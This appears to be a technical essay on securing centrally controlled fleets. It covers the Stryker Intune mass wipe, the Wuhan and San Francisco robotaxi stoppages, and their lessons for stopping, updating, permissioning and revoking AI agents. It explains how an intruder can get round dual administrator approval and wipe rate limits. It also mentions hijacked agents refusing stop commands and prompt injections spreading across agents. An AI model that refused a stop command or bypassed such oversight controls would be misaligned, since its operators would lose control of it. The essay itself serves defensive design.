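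### Three hours of wipe commands

Stryker managed its devices with Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that lets administrators install software, set security rules and erase devices remotely. Companies mostly use the erase command, called a remote wipe, to protect data on lost or stolen devices.

The fullest account of the attack comes from an unnamed source in BleepingComputer's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed*. The intruder took over an administrator account and used it to create a new Global Administrator. Between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC, the middle of the night in Michigan, the intruder wiped almost 80,000 devices, or more than 400 a minute. In Ireland, Stryker's largest base outside the US, the company sent more than 5,000 workers home that day, according to Irish news reports cited by Krebs on Security (2026).

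TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* says the first account belonged to an Intune administrator. That role alone does not normally allow someone to appoint a Global Administrator, so either the account had wider powers or the public reports leave out a step.

Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed a much larger attack, saying it had wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and stolen 50 terabytes of data. The Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry used Handala's website to claim the attack. Handala had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and BleepingComputer reports that investigators found no sign of stolen data. The lower figure is more plausible for a company with 56,000 employees, but it comes from a single unnamed source, and Stryker's public updates don't confirm either number.

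Stryker said at first that it had found no malware. By 23 March, its investigators had found a malicious file that the intruder used to run commands and hide, though the file could not spread, according to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026). This is consistent with the report that the intruder used Intune to wipe the devices. CISA (2026) also treats the attack as a misuse of legitimate management software, in an alert written with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker.

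### A month to recover

The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker's electronic ordering systems went down, so sales representatives took orders manually where they could. Delays in shipping implants made to fit individual patients forced the rescheduling of some operations in the week of 16 March.

Most factories and critical production lines were running again by 26 March, according to Reuters' *Stryker says manufacturing mostly restored after cyberattack* (2026). On 9 April, 29 days after the attack, Stryker told the US financial regulator in its *Form 8-K/A* (2026) that manufacturing was fully operational and that it had restored its ordering and distribution systems. Stryker said the attack had a material effect on operations that would show in its first-quarter results, but it did not expect a material effect on its full-year forecast.

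The backlog lasted longer. When Stryker reported its second-quarter results, chief executive Kevin Lobo said he expected the backlog to reach a "manageable level" by the end of the third quarter, according to MedTech Dive. Hospital beds were a particular problem because they take a long time to make.

### Why the devices carried out the command

A managed device accepts commands from its management service, and the wipe commands came from that service. Security software on a laptop looks for malicious programs or suspicious behaviour, but a wipe from Intune is a normal administrative action. The devices had no independent way to tell that the person at the console was an intruder.

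A device could ask its user to confirm before it erases itself. That would have saved many of Stryker's laptops, but it would also let a thief refuse the wipe, which would defeat the purpose of the command.

Some employees had enrolled their own phones to read work email, and they lost personal data. Companies often promise not to erase such data, but Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* points out that this is usually only a policy, and the management software can still do it. Some people who said they worked for Stryker also reported losing the authentication apps they needed to log in, which made it harder for them to get back to work.

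Being offline probably protected some devices for a while. BlackBerry's *Set an expiry time for commands* explains that in BlackBerry's console, a wipe stays pending until the device connects. Intune also has to reach a device to wipe it, so a laptop switched off that night would presumably have been safe until someone turned it on. Several people claiming to be Stryker employees said the company had told them to remove Intune urgently.

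### Products outside the console

Stryker's connected medical products kept working. The company said its LIFEPAK devices, which ambulance crews use to monitor and restart patients' hearts, had their own security and operated independently of its network. SurgiCount, which helps surgical teams track sponges, ran in a cloud environment with no connection to Stryker's corporate Microsoft systems. Its devices can also work without Wi-Fi for up to 30 days, with some functions missing. Stryker's connected beds were also unaffected, so hospitals could keep using them while the company was unable to make new ones.

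The separation was incomplete. Vocera Ease, another Stryker product, ran on Amazon's cloud but relied on Microsoft's Entra ID for logins. Stryker said the attack did not affect this component, but a Global Administrator might be able to disrupt such a product if its logins depended on the same tenant.

Some hospitals disconnected from Stryker anyway, including from LIFENET, a service that sends heart readings from ambulances to emergency doctors. Stryker said LIFENET was working normally, but hospitals couldn't easily check this themselves on the first day. Maryland's emergency medical service told crews who could not send a reading to describe it over the radio, which was slower and less precise but did not depend on Stryker.

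### Narrower roles and stronger logins

CISA's alert of 18 March makes three main recommendations, all based on guidance that Microsoft (2026) had published a few days earlier. The advice covers Intune, but CISA says the same principles apply to other management software.

The first is to give administrators narrower roles. Intune can limit what an administrator may do and which devices they may do it to. A help-desk worker in Ireland, for example, could have permission to reset Irish phones but not to wipe laptops in Michigan. This would limit the damage if an ordinary administrator's account were stolen, much as dividing a fleet into cells would. It offers little protection if the stolen account belongs to a Global Administrator, who can change the roles.

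Microsoft therefore advises companies to keep powerful roles few and temporary, as it does with the administrator roles for agents. The security consultancy TrustedSec explains that if an account is always privileged, anyone who steals its session token has those privileges at any hour. If the privileges are only activated temporarily, a token stolen overnight might be of little use.

The second recommendation is phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware security key that works only with the genuine site. An attacker with a fake login page can collect a password and a texted code, but cannot use the key's response on the real site. How the intruder got the first Stryker account is not publicly clear, so a key may or may not have stopped the attack. It would not stop someone who stole a session token after a genuine login, so Microsoft also recommends checking the device and location and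 giving administrators separate, better-protected computers.

Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues that measures like these harden administrators' access but don't fully address the architecture. The criticism is fair because a well-protected console can still erase the whole fleet.

### A second administrator's approval

CISA's third recommendation is to require a second administrator's approval for wipes and other high-impact changes. Suppose Ana, an administrator, wants to wipe a stolen laptop. She submits the command with a written reason, and Intune holds it. Ben, a member of the approver group, reads the request and approves or rejects it. If he approves it, Ana must return to the request and select "Complete" before Intune sends the wipe.

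According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, nobody can approve their own request, not even a Global Administrator. Companies can also require approval for changes to apps, scripts, roles and the approval rules themselves. A request expires if nobody acts on it within three days. Intune doesn't notify Ben that a request is waiting, so Ana has to contact him while the thief has the laptop. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* lists this kind of delay among the risks.

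This would have stopped an intruder who had only one Intune administrator's account. But one person with two accounts can meet the requirement. Recast Software, which sells tools for managing devices, points out that a Global Administrator can create a second administrator account, add it to the approvers and use it to approve their own requests. The Stryker intruder reportedly had two administrator accounts already.

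Requiring approval for role changes may not prevent this. The approvers belong to a security group in Entra ID, so someone who controls Entra ID can presumably add an approver without needing approval in Intune. Recast says a Global Administrator can also change the approval rules directly. If changes to those rules need approval too, the added approver can give it.

Dual approval offers a little protection against a compromised Global Administrator, though Recast concludes that it offers "zero protection". The intruder would have to take extra steps, and each one could set off an alert. A waiting period would make those alerts more useful. If a new approver could not approve anything for 24 hours, and nobody could shorten that period from the same console, the real administrators would have a day to notice the intruder's extra account.

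Exceptions to dual approval create other ways around it. Microsoft applies dual approval to commands that programs send through Intune's interface, but Recast Software explains that companies can exempt their automation programs. An intruder with an exempt program's credential could make changes without a second person's approval. Microsoft also recommends a documented emergency procedure for changes that cannot wait, with a review afterwards. Companies need to protect that procedure as carefully as the normal one.

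### Limiting how fast a command spreads

Another defence is to limit how many devices a command can affect in a given time. Omnissa's Workspace ONE, a competitor to Intune, has such a limit for wipes. In Omnissa's example, if more than ten devices are wiped within 20 minutes, the system holds all further wipes until an administrator has checked them. At the speed reported for Stryker, an attacker would reach that threshold in about two seconds. Some further commands might already have been sent, but most of the fleet would not be wiped.

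VMware recommends setting limits according to the risk of each command. Status requests can go to a large batch of devices because they do little harm, while wipes need a much lower limit. VMware's *Protect your devices from the App Removal Commands* describes a threshold that the product can also set for commands that remove apps.

This limit shares a weakness with dual approval, because administrators set the threshold and release held commands in the same console that sends the wipes. Omnissa allows changes to the threshold only at the top levels of the organisation, so a regional administrator could not raise it, but an intruder with full control could. A limit that the console cannot change quickly would be safer.

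### Stop, update and permission commands for agents

A control plane for AI agents can also send commands to the whole fleet. The same limits could apply there, but they would be dangerous for some commands because an operator may need to stop every agent at once.

With a strict limit of ten agents every 20 minutes, stopping 80,000 agents would take 111 days. Waiting an hour to stop 1,000 agents that each make ten requests a minute would also allow 600,000 more requests. Letting each agent refuse the command would be worse still, since a hijacked agent could refuse to stop, just as a thief could refuse to let a stolen device be wiped.

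A stop command should therefore take effect immediately, with a second administrator reviewing it afterwards. An intruder could still use it to halt the business, but the damage would be much easier to repair than Stryker's if the agents kept their files and settings. Deleting agents and their data is closer to a wipe, so it should be a separate command with stricter limits.

| Command | Suitable limits | Cost in an emergency |
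|---|---|---|
| Stop agents but keep their data | Review afterwards | No delay, but an intruder can halt the fleet |
| Delete agents and their data | Second approval, a delay and a rate limit | Little, if operators can stop the agents first |
| Update agents | Small batches at first, and local refusal of unsigned versions | Most agents get an urgent fix late |
| Reduce permissions | Review afterwards | No delay, but an intruder can block work |
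| Increase permissions | Second approval, a delay and a local maximum | Agents may lack the rights to repair damage |

Updates are the hardest to classify. Sending a new version to a few agents first gives operators time to notice a fault or a malicious change. But if the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, the agents updated last remain exposed while they wait. Operators could stop those agents until they are updated, but this would mean lost work.

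Permission changes are easier to handle because reductions and increases can be treated differently. A payment service with its own daily cap could apply reductions from the control plane immediately but refuse any increase above the cap. An intruder at the console could then stop Maria's invoice agent from paying anyone, but could not authorise it to empty the company's account. Changing the cap should require a login that the control plane's administrators don't have.

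## Robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan and San Francisco

Stryker lost its devices because an intruder controlled the console. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in San Francisco in December 2025, and Baidu's stopped in Wuhan in March 2026, both without any known attacker. These are driverless cars, not language-model agents. Each car steers and brakes using its own onboard software but also relies on a central platform and remote staff.

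### The evening in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, has its largest Chinese fleet in Wuhan, with more than 1,000 driverless cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of them stopped in the middle of the road. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that calls to the police began at 8:57 p.m. and that traffic officials went out with Apollo Go staff. Early the next morning, the police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said nobody was hurt.

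In a video described by a Reuters report in The Standard, a traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped. A later Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says 80 to 100 cars stopped on the city's ring roads and other main roads. That is roughly a tenth of the fleet, but the reports don't give the number of cars in service that evening.

Lu Guanggu was riding in a Baidu robotaxi on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when it stopped. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still listed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the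 main carriageway only after its SOS system responded.

Other passengers had different experiences with the emergency button, at a time when the cars and everyone in them needed help from the same company. One reached an operator in under 20 seconds and got out, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another pressed it repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

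There were also collisions. Wang describes online videos of stopped robotaxis that other vehicles had rear-ended, and Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) also mentions crashes. The authorities have not published a count.

### An unconfirmed cause

The most specific explanation comes from 凤凰网科技's July account, which names no source. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy, a rule for what a driverless car does when it cannot safely continue. In this case, the rule was to stop in place. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

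Some other evidence supports this explanation. The message in Lu's car and the operator who spoke to the passenger with the working SOS button both blamed the network, though these may have been stock answers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was a likelier cause of so many simultaneous stops than a failure of the driving software. Simultaneous stops suggest a shared cause, but a faulty software update could also stop many cars at once. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) considered both a communication fault and a flaw in the algorithms as possible causes.

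An industry insider suggested to The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check. This may be the same explanation as the loss of the cloud platform, which could have triggered the check.

A complete loss of contact makes it harder to explain why emergency calls got through, or why Lu's car moved once the SOS system responded. The calls may have used a separate phone connection, or the platform may have failed only partly. A partial failure would also help explain why the reports cover only a tenth of the fleet. Lost contact is still the most likely cause, but it is unconfirmed.

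### Why a hundred safe stops are dangerous

Stopping, the physical equivalent of failing closed, is a sensible default for one car. A car that may no longer be able to drive safely will usually do less harm standing still than moving. Other drivers can go around it, and the operator can send someone to collect it.

The rule works less well in a common-cause failure, where one fault disables many units at once because they share a component. Suppose an operator has ten recovery crews, and each needs half an hour to reach a car and move it. Clearing 100 stopped cars would take five hours, or longer if the crews get stuck in the traffic jam. The stopped cars also block the detours that drivers would take around a single breakdown.

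The danger also depends on the type of road. A car that stops on a quiet side street is a nuisance, but on a ring road it blocks fast traffic and its passengers cannot safely walk away. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) reports that the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr and local media made a similar point after the stoppage. A safe stop can be the right response for each car and still create a new danger for the city when dozens of cars do it together.

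Zhu thinks the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A car that has lost only its connection should be able to do that, because its cameras, steering and brakes still work. A car with a failed sensor may have to stop immediately. Making cars stop immediately in both cases is a simple rule to test, but it also stops cars that could have pulled over.

Pulling over has its own risks. An elevated road may have no shoulder, and many cars heading for the same exit could block it. The operator also can't warn a disconnected car about a closed road or order it to stop. The local rule should therefore let the car go only as far as the nearest suitable place to stop.

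### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out across the city. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at the dark lights with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of intersections, so drivers had to swerve around them.

Three days later, Waymo published its explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). According to this account, Waymo's cars can handle a dark traffic light on their own by treating the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car occasionally sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it goes. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller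 power cuts.

This time, so many cars asked at once that the requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo doesn't give the number of requests or staff, or the length of the delays, but an invented example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Ten people who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If the cars send 15 requests a minute, the staff can keep up. If a power cut doubles that to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait ten minutes.

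Answering requests in the order they arrive may not clear the streets either. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent, because the person answering a car's request may not know which other cars it is blocking.

Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet a software update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

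The update should reduce the number of confirmation requests, which is a better remedy than hiring more people to answer them, because a larger power cut could overwhelm a larger staff too. The cars still depend partly on the centre, since news of a regional power cut presumably has to come from outside the car. But one message can cover every intersection in the area, whereas each confirmation covers only one. The disadvantage is that humans check fewer crossings, so the cars have to judge more of them correctly on their own.

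Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the disabled traffic lights. That explanation serves the company's interests, though it also admits that its own delays contributed.

### A lost link and an overloaded help desk

| | Wuhan | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong first | A "system failure", probably lost contact with the cloud platform | A power cut that disabled traffic lights |
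| What the cars lacked | Probably a working connection | Prompt answers from remote staff |
| What they did | About 100 stopped, many on main roads | Many crossed dark intersections, but some stopped and waited |
| What the centre could still do | Answer some emergency calls | Direct the fleet to park |
| Most useful remedy | A local rule for reaching a safe place | Fewer decisions that need confirmation |

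Preparing for one of these failures does not protect an operator from the other. A backup connection might have helped in Wuhan, but it would have made little difference in San Francisco, where requests were reaching Waymo faster than its staff could answer them. A larger staff would not have helped cars that couldn't contact it.

The San Francisco failure is also harder to detect. A car can detect a dropped connection, but it can't easily tell a slow answer from a normal one until it has waited too long. Each request therefore needs a time limit, after which the car stops waiting and moves to a safe place by itself. Sending the request before the car enters the intersection would be even better.

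### China's suspension and its new standard

Chinese regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and called for an industry-wide safety review. The review ended in late June, and some cities then gradually began issuing permits again, according to unnamed people quoted by The Straits Times. One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

Apollo Go took longer to return to Wuhan. Early reports conflicted over whether the service had already resumed, but its customer service confirmed on 1 April that it had suspended rides across the city. In early July, residents began filming its cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August, people could book rides in three districts. 金融科技日报 described a limited restart, mostly on suburban roads. One user completed a trip, but orders in another district went unanswered for a long time.

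Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed. Passengers therefore have no way to know whether the cars would behave differently if the same fault happened again.

The Chinese government had begun writing a mandatory safety standard before the Wuhan stoppage. It covers Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may prompt a person to take over, and Level 4 cars such as robotaxis, which don't need a driver in the conditions they are designed for. Under the February draft, if a Level 3 car's driver didn't respond, the car would have to carry out a minimal-risk strategy, which could include moving out of the way of traffic, according to Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). For Level 4, the draft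 limited the role of remote staff in driving the car but let them help with collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026).

A revised draft was open for comment from 17 to 24 June, according to 新华网's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026). In 凤凰网科技's paraphrase, if the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must carry out a reasonable control strategy and may not leave the problem to remote staff. Global China EV's *LiDAR mandate in China’s first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* reports that a Level 4 system may not rely on remote assistance to do the driving.

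China issued the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Xiao and Ge (2026) report in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* that it replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text, and 聯合新聞網's *陸發布自駕系統安全要求* adds that the text specifies when a car must start its minimal-risk strategy and how to carry it out. Neither summary includes the rule on lost communication, so the final wording may differ from the June draft.

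Even the June wording might not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage. If the cars did stop because of an onboard rule, they were already acting locally, and whether that was "reasonable" depends on how regulators judge a stop in a traffic lane. It may be more useful to require the system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, since such a driver wouldn't stop on a ring road because their phone had lost its signal.

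The standard also relies on manufacturers' safety files and tests of the vehicle. These can show whether one car responds well to a lost connection, but a test of one car won't show what happens when a hundred respond the same way on the same roads.

Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October, require the operator to send someone to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. Each vehicle needs its own remote safety officer by default, although the authorities can approve one officer for up to three vehicles. These staffing levels would make a queue like the one in San Francisco much less likely, but even with three vehicles per officer, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need at least 334 officers on duty. The 15-minute rule would be hard to meet if 100 cars stopped at once.

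### How an AI agent can stop safely

An AI agent that loses contact with its control plane can leave a transaction half finished, though it won't block a road like a stopped robotaxi. Suppose Maria's invoice agent tells the bank to pay a supplier $430, then loses contact before it marks the invoice as paid. If the agent freezes, the company's ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid, and Maria or another agent may pay it again. If the agent carries on, it may keep paying invoices when nobody can stop it.

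The equivalent of pulling over is to start no new payments and leave the current one in a state that someone else can safely take over:

| State of the payment | Safe action |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't sent it | Cancel it and leave the invoice unpaid |
| The bank has confirmed it | Mark the invoice as paid |
| The agent has sent it but has no reply | Mark the invoice as "in doubt" and block further payment until someone checks |

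The company has to prepare for this before the connection fails. Each payment needs a unique reference, so that the bank can recognise and refuse a duplicate. The agent's machine also needs its own record of each step, in case it can't reach the ledger either.

An enforcement point that refuses every request during an outage would also refuse the request to mark the invoice as paid. The control plane could solve this by issuing a second permission whenever it approves a payment, which would allow changes only to that invoice's status and last somewhat longer than the permission to pay. A hijacked agent could use it to mislabel one invoice, but not to send more money.

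A small, fixed program outside the AI model should do this work. An operator could then stop a hijacked agent immediately, and the program would still tidy up the unfinished payment.

Operators also need a plan for reconnecting agents. If 1,000 agents regain contact at once, they may all request new tokens, which could overload the control plane just as it recovers, while staff receive many doubtful invoices to check. Restarting the agents in groups, much as Waymo brought its cars back in waves, would give the platform and the staff time to catch up.

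## Centralised and per-unit security compared in numbers

Per-unit security makes a company with 1,000 AI agents more likely to lose a few of them to attackers every year, while centralised security makes it more likely to lose none for decades and then all of them at once. There is little data on how often either happens to real fleets, so all the inputs in the following models are illustrative.

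### Ten agents a year, or all of them once a century

Suppose each agent has its own keys and limits, and attackers have a 1% chance of compromising it in any year, independently of the others. The company should expect to lose 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 agents a year. The chance of losing more than 20 is about 0.15%, and the chance of losing all 1,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

Now suppose one control plane holds the keys for all 1,000 agents and has the same 1% chance of being compromised each year. Leaving aside attacks on individual agents, the expected loss is again 10 agents a year (1% of 1,000). But the company would lose all 1,000 agents at once, on average in one year out of 100, and none in the other years.

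If losing 1,000 agents is exactly 1,000 times as bad as losing one, the two arrangements are equally good. For most companies, losing the whole fleet would probably be much worse than that, because they can work around the loss of ten agents but not of all 1,000. This favours per-unit security. However, if every agent can read the same customer database, an attacker needs to compromise only one to reach the data, and attackers will almost certainly compromise at least one agent in the per-unit fleet each year. Per-unit security therefore works best when each agent has narrow access.

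The comparison so far understates losses under central control, because prompt injections can still compromise agents that have a control plane. If each agent keeps its own 1% risk, the expected loss rises to 19.9 agents. A centre with a 1% risk adds about ten losses a year and can prevent at most ten, so it can't reduce the average loss.

A better-defended centre with a 0.1% risk of compromise adds only one expected loss across 1,000 agents, which it can offset by cutting the agents' individual risk by about a tenth. Such a low risk is achievable in principle, because a company can give one control plane protections, such as dual approval of dangerous commands, that it could never afford for 1,000 separate agents. But attackers also have much more to gain from the centre than from any single agent, so its risk may not stay that low.

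### When one cause hits every agent

A probability of 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ is reason to doubt the statistical model behind it. The agents in a fleet usually share the same AI model, software image and configuration, so a prompt injection that works on one may work on all of them.

Safety engineers know this problem from nuclear power stations, where a single cause can disable a pump and its backup together. They often use the beta-factor model, which the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. It divides each unit's risk p into two parts, using a fraction β for causes that affect every unit at once:

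Chance of a common failure = βp

Chance of a separate failure in each unit = (1 − β)p

With a p of 1% and a β of 10%, the company has a 0.1% chance each year of losing all 1,000 agents together. Each agent also has a 0.9% chance of failing separately, so the company loses about nine in an ordinary year. The average is still about ten agents a year, but losing the whole fleet, which was practically impossible before, can now be expected about once in 1,000 years.

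| β | Chance of losing the whole fleet in a year | Separate losses in an ordinary year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Practically zero | 10 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9.9 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 100% | 1% | 0 |

When 100% of the risk is common to all agents, a per-unit fleet is as exposed as one with a single centre. Adding agents doesn't reduce the common risk, because the same cause would affect them too.

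### How independent are AI-built systems?

Nobody seems to have measured β for a fleet of agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents that share a base model or tools may fail together, but says the evidence from deployed systems is limited. An experiment on AI-written software gives a rough idea of what β might be.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 test in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Those programs tended to fail on the same inputs, which weakened the case for running several versions and taking a majority vote. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five AI coding tools, which used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. The researchers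 then ran each of these programs on the same million random inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be much larger when the points form a long, thin triangle.

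Using different tools reduced identical failures only modestly. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 55% of those from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same tool.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. If the failures had been independent, voting would have left fewer than one per million. About a third of the failures remained after voting, which corresponds to a β of roughly 34%. This is only a loose analogy for break-ins, because the failures were wrong answers on random inputs. An attacker might do better than random inputs by looking for the flaw that the agents share and using it on all of them.

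Using a different model to check the agents may also give less protection over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that if a single malicious prompt makes every agent give the same wrong answer, that answer can look reliable.

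The beta-factor model also leaves out attacks that spread from agent to agent. Suppose attackers compromise ten agents, and each compromised agent passes the injection to an average of r others. The expected total is 10 / (1 − r), which is 20 agents if r is 0.5 and 100 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the injection can spread through the whole fleet. Operators can't rely on the agents to stop it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a study by Barrak in which later agents in a chain corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Restricting which agents may message each other would lower r.

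### A centre that must approve every action

If a central service must approve every action and is up 99.9% of the time, the whole fleet stops for about 8.8 hours a year, which is 0.1% of 8,760 hours. Downtime grows when an action depends on several central services. If it needs an identity service, a policy engine and a gateway, each up 99.9% of the time and failing independently, all three are up together about 99.7% of the time and the fleet stops for about 26 hours a year.

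Slow answers also cause trouble. Rose and colleagues advise organisations to have enough capacity for the expected workload or be able to add it quickly. At 60 actions a minute each, 1,000 agents send 1,000 requests a second. If the centre can handle 1,200 a second and goes down for ten minutes while requests pile up, 600,000 will be waiting when it recovers. Because new requests keep arriving, it can reduce the backlog by only 200 a second, so the fleet needs another 50 minutes to catch up.

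Replicating the decision point reduces downtime less than it would if the copies failed independently. Two independent copies, each up 99.9% of the time, would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year. Real copies share software, configuration and administrators, so the beta-factor model applies to them too. If 10% of their downtime has a common cause, the fleet stops for about 53 minutes a year. A third copy would reduce that by only about 25 seconds, so the company would do better to make the copies more different from one another.

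An enforcement point should normally ask the copy of the policy engine in its own availability zone, because a request that moves between zones is more likely to reach a faulty one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each region into these zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power supplies. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* considers a request that passes through several services, each spread over three zones, when one zone has a fault that the health checks miss. The request has a 2/3 chance of avoiding the faulty zone at each service, so the chance over three services is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If the request stays in one zone throughout, the chance is 2/3.

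### What a cached decision costs

Tokens from earlier decisions help the fleet survive short outages, but they lengthen the revocation window.

An agent that takes 60 actions a minute could take up to 3,600 actions after revocation if its token lasts 60 minutes, or up to 300 if its token lasts five minutes. These maximums apply when the administrator revokes access just after the agent has received a new token. On average, the token is halfway through its life at revocation, so the numbers are half as large.

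The next table compares three arrangements for the 1,000 agents. It assumes that the centre's 8.8 hours of downtime consist of about 53 outages of ten minutes each, that token expiry times are evenly spread, and that each agent requests a new token only when the old one expires.

| Arrangement | Requests to the centre per minute | Work lost per agent per year | Most actions after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
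| Central approval of every action | 60,000 | 8.8 hours | Practically none |
| Five-minute tokens | 200 | 6.6 hours | 300 |
| 60-minute tokens | 17 | 0.7 hours | 3,600 |

Five-minute tokens do little for availability in this example because they all expire during a ten-minute outage, but they reduce the load on the centre 300-fold. The 60-minute tokens prevent most of the lost work. They would help much less if all the downtime came in one long outage, because each agent would then stop for about 8.3 hours.

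If agents renew their 60-minute tokens after 30 minutes instead of at expiry, each has at least 30 minutes left when an outage begins, so a ten-minute outage doesn't stop any of them. The centre handles twice as many renewals, but that is still only about 33 a minute, and the maximum revocation window stays the same.

Tokens cover only the permissions they already contain. If Maria's invoice agent has a token for payments and needs to read a contract during an outage, it has to wait until the outage ends.

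### Working from the last good state

AWS calls a system statically stable if it keeps working as before when something it depends on fails. Its virtual-server service, EC2, is built this way. The control plane launches servers and distributes network rules, while each physical machine keeps a local copy of the information needed to direct traffic. If the control plane fails, customers may be unable to launch new servers, but existing ones continue to run.

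AWS has found that control planes fail more often than data planes because they are more complex, so it tries to recover from failures without using them. For example, a service spread over three zones normally runs at about 66% of its tested capacity, so that if one zone fails, the other two can take over without launching anything. Similarly, a company that plans to replace failed agents should have the replacements and their credentials ready, since it may be unable to issue them during the failure.

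The security drawback is that machines also miss rule changes during the outage. AWS gives new firewall rules as an example. If Maria's company had tightened its payment limit just before the control plane failed, some enforcement points could keep applying the old one. If old rules had no time limit, the revocation window would last as long as the outage, and a revoked agent could take 28,800 actions during an eight-hour outage.

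An enforcement point can avoid this by keeping the last good rules for a fixed time and then moving to a narrower set. It might apply the full rules for 30 minutes, then allow only reading, and refuse everything after four hours. Robotaxis need a similar local fallback when they lose contact. The right times depend on whether an idle agent or one that nobody can stop would be worse for the company.

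### Pushing a revocation to every enforcement point

Instead of waiting for tokens to expire, the centre can notify the services that accept them. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) is the OpenID Foundation's standard for these messages. It defines the types of event that a transmitter, such as an identity provider, can report to receivers, such as a payment service. CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so a company can use it for agents.

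Suppose an administrator ends the invoice agent's session. The identity provider sends a "session revoked" event to the payment service, which looks up the session and refuses its next request. If the event takes two seconds to arrive, an agent making 60 payments a minute can make about two more payments, instead of up to 3,600 over an hour.

Several other events are useful for agents:

| Event | Possible use in a fleet |
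|---|---|
| Token claims change | Reduce an agent's role to read-only without ending its session |
| Credential change | Report that someone has added or revoked a certificate |
| Device compliance change | Restrict agents on a machine that no longer meets security rules |
| Risk level change | Add checks when an agent's risk rises from low to high |

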